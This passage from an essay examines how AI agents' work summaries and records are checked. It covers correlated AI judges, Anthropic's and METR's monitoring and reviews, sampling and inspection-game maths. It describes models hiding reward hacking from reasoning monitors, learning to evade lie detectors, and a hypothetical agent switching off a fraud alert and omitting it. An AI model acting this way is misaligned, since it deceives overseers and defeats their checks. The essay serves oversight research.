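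Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both will be marked wrong. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their AI checkers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A checker that shares a misconception with the agent will tend to approve the agent's mistake.

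Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of similar checkers is worth. If *k* is the number of checkers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes is roughly:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Equally accurate independent voters would have been right in more than 99.9 percent of such cases. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. The models are also old now.

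More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to diagnose 100 mistakes by maths pupils. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnosis that two human raters had settled on. The raters had scored only 0.59 with each other before settling on it, so their diagnosis was open to doubt too. Using a different kind of checker does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length.

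People may be more useful than another model as a second opinion. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. The errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for human and model errors.

To see what these figures could mean, suppose that two checkers each miss 20 percent of faulty summaries. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. With a correlation of *r*, the share is:

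0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

Of 1,000 faulty summaries, 40 would get past two independent checkers, about 106 past a person and a model, and 136 past two models. The two models would agree most often, which might make the company more confident in them and would lower its two-checker estimate of unseen errors.

### AI critics that help people

A company could keep a person in charge and use the second model as a critic that points out possible errors to her. Early results were mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looked for bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did not beat the model alone.

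Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested which kind of help works best. Their AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and was right 87.7 percent of the time. It was right only about 60 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People did better on those sentences, so the researchers gave them to people to judge.

Without help, individual raters were right on 69.3 percent of the 280 items. When they saw the fact-checker's search results and the quotes it had selected, this rose to 73.3 percent. The quotes helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Combining the fact-checker's confident verdicts with majority votes from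 raters who had seen the quotes gave 91.3 percent accuracy overall.

In a later round, the raters had become more skilled, and the quotes no longer helped them. Showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on these difficult sentences. An experienced engineer might therefore gain less from a critic than a beginner would, though the raters in this study were online workers.

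Shi and colleagues found that help can make people repeat a model's mistakes. They offered some raters three possible answers with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5 percent without help and 61.7 percent with it. But on questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly, the share people got right fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. A second kind of help, which split the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, but a company that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were correcting the model less often.

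Both studies suggest showing reviewers the passages before the verdicts. Shi and colleagues also recommend testing whether people should record their own judgment before seeing the model's advice. The small unaided group in the study by Recchia and colleagues had already raised this idea.

### Choosing the passages

A checker may need only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim in an answer, which together made up 11 percent of the source. With only these sentences, the checker found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source.

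That figure is limited evidence, because a checker that complains a lot will find many errors whatever it reads. When Kumar and colleagues removed the relevant sentences and left the rest of the source, the checker still found about 94 percent as many errors. Its false complaints are better evidence. They rose only from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer when the checker saw just the relevant sentences, but nearly tripled when those sentences were removed.

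Giving a checker irrelevant material can be worse than giving it none. In another test, providing the source for a different question raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. False material is even more dangerous. When three companies' models read the same false passages in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), they agreed almost completely and were wrong 99 percent of the time.

Whoever selects the passages therefore strongly influences the verdict. If a search tool had left out the passage on building costs, the informed checker would have had no reason to question the assistant's reply. The agent should not select the passages, because it could choose log entries that support its own summary. Italy's Massimario guards against a bad selection by letting the headnote's writer overrule the first magistrate's choice.

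An honest search tool can also miss things if it starts from the summary's claims. It would probably skip the log entry about the fraud alert, which the refund summary doesn't mention. The 11 percent test did not measure this problem, because it counted only errors in what an answer said. To catch an omission, the check has to start from the record. Software could list every file and setting that the agent changed, and the checker could then look for each change in the summary. That list would include the fraud alert even if nobody had thought to ask about it.

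Citations make the checker's complaints easier to verify, because an engineer can look up the cited sentence much as a lawyer looks up a pinpoint citation. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The improvement was smaller than they had predicted, but the checker still found almost as many errors as before. When the checker finds nothing wrong, however, it has nothing to cite, so the engineer would need a list of the passages it read to see whether it had skipped anything important.

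## How AI developers and outside reviewers rely on summaries in practice

AI companies already use models to decide which of their agents' records people should read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, describes one such system. After agents working inside the company finish a task, a monitoring model reads their records. By the summer of 2026, it covered about half of the text those agents handled. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to researchers to read.

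These researchers are better placed than an engineer who sees only a summary of the refund repair, because they read the full records. But models choose the 50 records they read. If the monitor didn't flag switching off the fraud alert, no person would read that record, just as the lawyer with the overheated orchids never opened the cases whose headnotes looked irrelevant. The researchers can learn from flagged records how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but very little about what it misses.

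In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a late August post, Anthropic wrote that it had extended the monitoring to most other uses of agents inside the company. It also wrote that it had paused some of its riskier training exercises, and that a few would stay paused until people had reviewed them by hand.

### The incident that a search missed

Anthropic had a particular reason to tighten its monitoring that summer, because Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in a few hacking tests built by an outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what happened.

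The company had about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have been online. It wanted to disclose any break-ins quickly, so it had an AI agent search the transcripts, and on July 30 it announced three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

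Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The wider search caught the incident that the first one had missed, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about that incident when it designed the search. The reviewer was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, and AI checkers tend to judge models like themselves leniently. The first stage, a scan for web addresses, could only find trouble that involved the internet, so it would have missed an agent that switched off a fraud alert on the company's own machines.

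Staff first found the missing transcripts because they were preparing to hand records to an outside reader, not because they had a better search. Lawyers would recognise the experience of rereading a file more carefully when the other side is about to see it.

In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Greg Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". It asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, saying that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

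A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Filters that are off raise no alarms, so a manager who read a weekly count of alarms would have seen no sign of the problem. To find it, she would have had to compare the number of conversations the filters checked with the number that took place.

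### Shortened reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a shortened version. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary, partly to keep the full text from competitors. A user who doubts the summary cannot check it against the full reasoning.

A summary can leave out the detail a reviewer needs. Suppose the refund agent writes, "The fraud alert keeps blocking my test, so I'll switch it off and run the test again." A summariser might turn this into "Adjusts the settings and reruns the test." This is accurate, but it doesn't mention the fraud alert, so an engineer would see no reason to investigate.

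The developer's staff can open the full text, and outside reviewers sometimes can. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR had access to the models' full reasoning, according to its own description in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which of their non-public evidence the public report could include. So METR could compare the reasoning with the agents' actions, but readers of the public report had to rely on METR's summary.

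Even the full reasoning is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is also becoming less informative.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported in October 2026 how training can make written reasoning less informative. Models in training sometimes use a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

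Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

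If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, a 26 percent rise would mean 126 at the end, though the number of shortcuts is only roughly what Google measured.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts rose by a quarter, and the number that no reader of the reasoning could find quadrupled. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, and one who read every piece of reasoning would have found about a tenth fewer shortcuts.

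The model did not need to intend any of this. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests, an honest attempt passes 60 percent of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If the grader takes off half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the average scores are:

- honest attempt: 0.6
- shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- shortcut, not mentioned: 1

With the penalty, an honest solution scores higher than a shortcut the model discloses. But an undisclosed shortcut still scores highest, and training reinforces whatever does. To change what the model does, the grader would have to detect the shortcut in the solution itself, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

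Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any model it released, and Google analysed the run afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the model's silence about shortcuts, but the increase in shortcuts may have come from more practice at the tasks.

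*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has had the same problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the August report, has a section on how often the company exposed its models' reasoning to pressure from grading. When Anthropic built a new monitor for its training exercises that summer, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

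However, leaving the reasoning ungraded does not protect the final summary. Users read the summary, so a developer has good reason to train its models to write better ones, and human ratings are an obvious way to do that. If reviewers give lower marks to a summary that mentions a switched-off fraud alert, the agent can improve its marks either by leaving the alert on or by switching it off and not mentioning it, and a rater who sees only the summary rewards both equally.

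### METR's review of the misalignment section

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as very low. In August it raised the rating to low. This rating depends heavily on three claims in the company's argument. The first is that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. The second is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. The third is that if a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

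METR had a fuller version of the report than the public. Anthropic told the public that its monitoring did not reach every agent and that there were simple ways to disable it, but it described the specific weaknesses only in the internal version. It withheld them from the public version because that text would end up in search engines and in training data for future models. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that learned where the gaps were might use them, but it left the public unable to judge how bad the gaps were.

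In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) doubted two of Anthropic's three claims. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

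Their best guess was still that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train its models to behave well. A rough calculation explains how the rating could survive worse news about the monitoring. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1 percent chance that it would be capable of it, and a 50 percent chance that the monitoring would miss the attempt:

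0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

If a reviewer concludes from the withheld examples that the monitoring would miss 90 percent of attempts, the risk rises only to 0.09 percent. But if a later model has a 30 percent chance of being capable, the risk with the same weak monitoring is 2.7 percent. These numbers are invented, and METR did not calculate the risk this way, but they illustrate why a reader who learned only that METR agreed with the rating would miss the most useful part of the review. METR's reasons, unlike Anthropic's, did not suggest that the risk might stay low as models improved.

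METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. It might have agreed with the rating even if the rating had been too low, so its agreement is weaker support than it sounds.

The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report. They were like a Supreme Court Justice who has a longer memo than his colleagues but hasn't seen the petition. They could notice what Anthropic had told them but withheld from the public, but not what it had left out of both versions of the report. Earlier in the year, another METR employee had tested the monitoring system directly, spending three weeks attacking it. That employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

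Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's right of approval resembles the author approval that courts use for headnotes, except that a judge approves a summary of her own opinion, while Anthropic could have blocked criticism of its own conduct. It allowed a fairly damaging criticism to appear. The *Risk Report* also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which has little independence, as would the refund agent's judgment of whether the summary of its own repair was fair.

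### More access and more redaction

Five days before METR published this review, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026), the company gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

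METR used its wider access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The November assessment drew on far more material than the October review, which had relied on one document and appeared in full, but the public had to take much of the new assessment on trust.

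Part of the private evidence did become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

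The public sentence contained nothing false if one accepts Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. An editor summarizing a case might similarly leave out that the court decided it by one vote and with serious doubts.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 have reached different conclusions as the reports, the models and METR's access have changed.

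| Published | Subject | What METR saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Risk from AI that automates research, in Anthropic's February report | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its "very low" rating |
| October | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report | The risk was low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
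| November | Risk from AI that automates research, in the August report | The internal version and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and the last from its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic probably wanted more than praise, since it kept inviting METR back. But each time, the public has depended on METR's judgment of evidence that the public could not read.

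Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to that dependence. An auditor can verify a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on what correct accounts look like, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. They also can't easily tell whether a model scored well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass the test. Cotra therefore argues that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgments. METR's November assessment supports this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Other researchers might have had better ideas if they had seen it.

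Publishing everything would have drawbacks too. Anthropic's case for withholding information is strongest for the weaknesses in its monitoring, which an attacker or a model could exploit. The case is weaker for evidence that would help competitors, because withholding it protects the company's business as well as the public's safety, and outsiders can't tell how much it serves each purpose.

Anthropic and METR at least mark many of the gaps. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as redacted. METR's March 2026 review covered an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In that review, METR disclosed that it had received five passages that the public had not. Under the newer terms, METR can state whether its findings depended on redacted information. Readers of headnotes get no such notice when an editor leaves out an exception.

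These documents are few, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which chose what to release. Its competitors may read more or fewer of their agents' records than it does. A company that publishes its failed searches and switched-off filters also looks worse than one that publishes nothing, which discourages further publishing. Zvi gives Anthropic credit for its disclosures, presuming that it did not silently omit the worst. METR's statements about redactions provide some assurance of that, but only for evidence that somebody has found. In July, METR could not have warned anyone that the fourth break-in was missing from Anthropic's account, because Anthropic did not know about it either.

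## How much checking is enough as the volume grows

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 flagged records a week, a tiny share of what its agents produced. A random sample of 50 records would have a 95 percent chance of including a bad one only if about 6 percent of all the records were bad. Auditors, nuclear inspectors and ticket inspectors also check a small share of what they are responsible for, and their mathematics can help an AI company decide how much to read.

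### Reading a random sample

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 summaries a day and a share *p* of them are bad. An engineer picks *n* summaries at random and compares each with the agent's record. The chance that all of them are good is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one bad summary, she has to bring that down to 5 percent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

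She must read 299 summaries if 1 percent are bad and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The formula leaves out the total number of summaries, which matters slightly in practice because each good summary she sets aside raises the share of bad ones among the rest. The middle column of the table accounts for this.

| Summaries in total | Number to read if 1 percent are bad | Number to read if exactly 10 are bad |
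|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | about 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | about 259,000 |

Auditors work on the same principle. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, states that the size of the population has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. In its example, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5 percent may accept the result if she finds no errors in a sample of 60 items. The formula gives almost the same sample size, 59.

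But a clean sample only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. After reading 299 good summaries out of a million, the engineer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent are bad, which still allows for nearly 10,000 bad ones. She might accept that if the errors were wrong file names, but not if each one hid a switched-off fraud alert. When errors are rare but serious, the last column matters more, and the number of summaries she has to read grows with the volume. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single disastrous summary in a million, she would have to read 950,000.

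Nuclear inspectors decide how much to check based on the amount of harm they want to prevent. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course on the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods, describes a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency worries about the loss of 75 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. To steal that much, a thief would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Inspectors who want a 50 percent chance of catching the theft need to measure only five assemblies. For plutonium, they aim for a 90 percent chance. An AI agent might do serious damage with one hidden change, so a company checking its work can't count on there being 15 hidden changes to find.

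The same difficulty arises inside one long summary. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how far a reviewer should trust a summary after checking some of its claims and finding no errors. In their example, half of all summaries are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. To be 80 percent sure that a summary is sound, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. If she always checks five, she misses both false claims 22 percent of the time in a bad summary of 10 claims, and 88 percent of the time in one of 80. An agent could therefore make a false claim harder to catch by adding true but trivial ones.

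These figures assume that the reader notices every bad summary she reads. If she notices only half of them, *p* in the formula becomes *p* / 2, and she has to read 598 summaries instead of 299. Each sample also supports only one conclusion. A company that wants the same assurance about each of 40 kinds of task needs 40 samples, or 11,960 summaries, which is more than its agents produce in a day.

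The sample must also come from the right list. The PCAOB warns auditors that they cannot find missing entries by sampling the entries a company recorded. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales might start from shipping documents instead. Likewise, the engineer has to sample the agents' changes, not the claims in their summaries, to find omissions such as the fraud alert.

Finally, the agent must not be able to tell which summaries someone will check. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to catch AI companies that secretly answer customers with a cheaper model than they advertise. If a company cheats on 10 percent of requests and the test recognises only 1 percent of the false answers, about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of catching it, even if it handles billions of requests a day. This works only if the company can't tell the auditor's requests from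 its customers', because otherwise it could answer the auditor honestly and still cheat its customers.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that Munich's fare inspectors in the 1990s collected only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them. An engineer can keep an AI agent from predicting which summaries she will check by choosing her sample after the agent has finished them. Guo and colleagues similarly request proof of an answer only after receiving the answer.

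### Summaries of summaries

A manager may read a summary that has passed through several models. One model summarises an agent's record, another combines the day's summaries, a third writes a weekly report, and a fourth shortens it. Suppose each stage keeps 98 percent of the statements accurate, errors at different stages are independent, and no later stage repairs them:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922

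About 8 percent of the statements are now wrong or missing, although each stage would look excellent if the company tested it separately. After ten stages, 18 percent would be wrong or missing.

The calculation is too pessimistic for a strong model that only has to pass facts along. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that models distort a text when they rewrite it repeatedly, mainly in translation. But in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in a work briefing after six handoffs, and most of the loss came in the first rewrite. A small, weak model kept only 61 to 82 percent, depending on the message format. Zeng also put a wrong name into some of the weak model's messages, and it was still there after three more handoffs in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, copied as faithfully as later readers copied Davis's headnote on corporations.

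For models that have to select information or reason from it, 98 percent per stage may be far too optimistic. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divided maths problems among several stages. In the worst case, a model solved 15.0 percent of the problems when each stage saw only the previous stage's message, and 55.5 percent when every stage also saw the original problem. They tested fairly small models, but one of the newest still lost 37 points. In another version of the task, the worst-affected model lost 36.5 points when one stage was told to list only the quantities in the problem, but only 7.0 when it was told to list the relationships between them as well.

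Bu and colleagues also tested showing the original problem to only one stage, and found that it helped most just after the stage that lost the information. On one set of problems, showing it to the stage before the loss was slightly worse than not showing it at all. A company that can give the full record to only one checker should therefore put that checker after the stage that cuts the most.

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a correction. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that when models rejected an earlier answer, they replaced it with another wrong one 53 to 94 percent of the time. Access to the source helps here too. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the maths experiment, found that an inspector model given the original problem raised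 accuracy by 36 to 61 points more than one without it. With two of the four models, the inspector without the problem changed nothing.

An average also gives every statement equal weight, but one lost word can matter more than the rest of a summary. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tracked the word "unverified" through a chain of models. Summarisers dropped this warning in 10 to 13 percent of outputs, and models that shortened notes for storage dropped it in 36 to 90 percent. At the end of the chain, a monitor decided whether to approve a risky action that someone claimed to have authorised. With the warning intact, three monitors approved at most 5 percent of these actions. After the notes passed through a summariser and a storage model, they approved 57 to 81 percent.

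### Making misreporting unprofitable

A check can work without finding most errors if the risk of getting caught discourages people from making them. Game theorists study this in inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who might profit from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field.

Suppose someone gains *g* by misreporting if nobody notices. If the inspector catches him, he loses the gain and pays a penalty *L*. If his chance of getting caught is *c*, his average payoff is:

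(1 − *c*) × *g* − *c* × *L*

This is negative when *c* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *L*), so above that threshold he does better to report honestly. If the penalty is 19 times the gain, the threshold is 1 / 20, or 5 percent. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state that is thinking of breaking an arms control treaty. The calculation assumes that the person knows the odds, cannot tell when the inspector is looking, and cares only about the payoff.

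The penalties for false citations look small by this measure. Suppose a lawyer saves $1,000 worth of time by not reading the cases she cites, and would pay $3,000 if caught, the median payment in the American cases. Reading them would be worthwhile only if she expected at least a 25 percent chance of getting caught. The damage to her reputation may cost her much more than $3,000, which would lower the threshold.

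Raising the penalty for misreporting can lead engineers to read fewer records, because they may assume that misreporting is rare. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the standard game, a larger penalty leads the auditor to check less often, while the amount of honesty depends only on the auditor's own incentives. One way to avoid this is to commit to a rate of checking in advance. In *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), the inspector announces a random schedule and sticks to it, and the other side obeys the rules as long as some inspections remain. A company could likewise announce that it checks one summary in 20, without revealing which, and keep checking at that rate even after months without finding an error.

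It's less clear what a penalty means for a model, which has no money or licence to lose. A company can reject its work, restrict its access or replace it, but nobody knows how reliably a model takes such threats into account. The nearest equivalent is a lower score during training, since training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. After training, a model usually learns nothing lasting from being caught in an error and may repeat it the next day. A contract can make the company that sells the model pay a penalty, which gives the company a reason to train the next one better.

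Penalties in training do not work quite as theory predicts. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that behaviour depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. A 2 percent chance of a fine of 50 should therefore work as well as a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested such combinations while training language models, and frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The likely reason is that a model in training learns from the scores it receives rather than by calculating the odds. At a 2 percent audit rate, 98 of every 100 attempts escape without a fine. Even a 5 percent audit rate with a huge penalty may therefore teach a model very little, though it might deter a person.

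Training on caught errors may also teach a model to avoid detection. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), researchers trained models using detectors that caught different shares of lies. Some were trained with GRPO, which scores new answers that the model produces as it learns. These models gave deceptive responses to most queries when the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies. DPO, which uses ready-made pairs of better and worse answers, led to far less deception. The simple threshold formula gives 70 percent if the penalty is a little under half the gain, but it assumes a fixed chance of detection, and the GRPO models learned to evade their detector.

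Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning seems to have had a similar effect. To guard against this, a company could set aside a random sample of its human checks and never use the results in training. The model would then not be trained to pass those checks, and the company would have a fairer measure of how often the model misreports.

### What each check costs

Checking each legal summary takes a great deal of work. An ICLR reporter completes one report every seven or eight working days on average, including time spent on cases that ICLR doesn't report. Other editors and a judge then read each report. In court, each side pays a lawyer to look for faults in the other's argument.

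Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $17.50 to check one AI answer in about 20 minutes. For a rough comparison, the table applies that price to 10,000 summaries a day. It also assumes that a model's approval costs five cents.

| Check | Cost per summary | All 10,000 | A random 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | $17.50 | $175,000 | $5,200 |
| Three readers, as at ICLR | $52.50 | $525,000 | $15,700 |
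| One person looks for faults and another decides | $35.00 | $350,000 | $10,500 |
| The agent approves the summary of its own work | $0.05 | $500 | $15 |

The company would need more than 400 people a day to check everything once, but about 13 could read the sample. These estimates are probably too low, because an agent's record can take much longer than 20 minutes to read. Approval by the agent is the only check that takes little staff time at full volume, but it is also the least independent.

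Lawyers can afford expensive checks because thousands of people may use the same headnote over several decades, and because parties to a lawsuit have enough at stake to pay lawyers to oppose each other. Most summaries of an agent's work have one reader, who uses them once. Spending $52.50 on a summary makes sense for the release of a payment system, but not for a change to a button's colour.

### Handing the work to a model

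A second model could compare all 10,000 summaries with the record for much less than people would charge. People would then only have to measure how good the model was. Whether this saves human work depends on how well the model separates good summaries from bad ones.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for working out the true share of good summaries from a checker's verdicts. If the checker accepts a share *s* of good summaries, a share *a* of bad ones and a share *q* of all summaries, the share that are good is:

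(*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the checker accepts 95 percent of good summaries, 40 percent of bad ones and 92 percent overall. The formula gives 0.52 / 0.55, so 94.5 percent are good and 5.5 percent are bad. But if the checker accepts 93 percent of good summaries, the formula gives 0.52 / 0.53, so 1.9 percent are bad. People would have to check many summaries to tell 93 percent from 95, and it might be easier to estimate the error rate directly.

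Choi and colleagues tested this with eight models that judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even if the models' verdicts had been free, only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human work. With the price of running the models included, those six saved money only if a human check cost more than a break-even amount, which ranged from $0.09 in the best case to $21.55 in the worst. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human checks as direct sampling. The best result came from GPT-5.5 checking a much weaker model, so it offers little help to a company that wants to check its strongest model.

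These results are about estimating an error rate. A checker that is no use for that can still stop many bad summaries, which may be what the company cares about most. But the more bad summaries it stops, the harder it is to measure how many remain. If 1 percent of summaries are bad and the checker removes nine tenths of those, the engineer has to read 2,995 of the rest, instead of 299, to have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. The remaining errors are also the ones a model missed, and she may find them hard to spot too.

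### Choosing what to check

The company could concentrate its checking on the summaries that matter rather than check everything. Auditors do this routinely. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to make the accounts seriously wrong by itself. Avenhaus adds that inspectors should look hardest where breaking the rules brings the greatest gain, because violations will be concentrated there.

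Choosing which summaries to check by subject can save a lot of reading. Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 summaries concern payments or security, and 5 percent of those are bad. An engineer who reads all 200 can find all ten bad ones. If she instead reads 299 at random from the whole 10,000, she will see only about six of the 200 and will probably find none of the ten bad ones.

However, someone has to identify the 200, and if the engineer chooses them from the summaries, she depends on the text she is supposed to check. She could miss a security change summarized as "Adjusts the settings and reruns the test." The Massimario avoids this problem only because its magistrates read nearly everything first.

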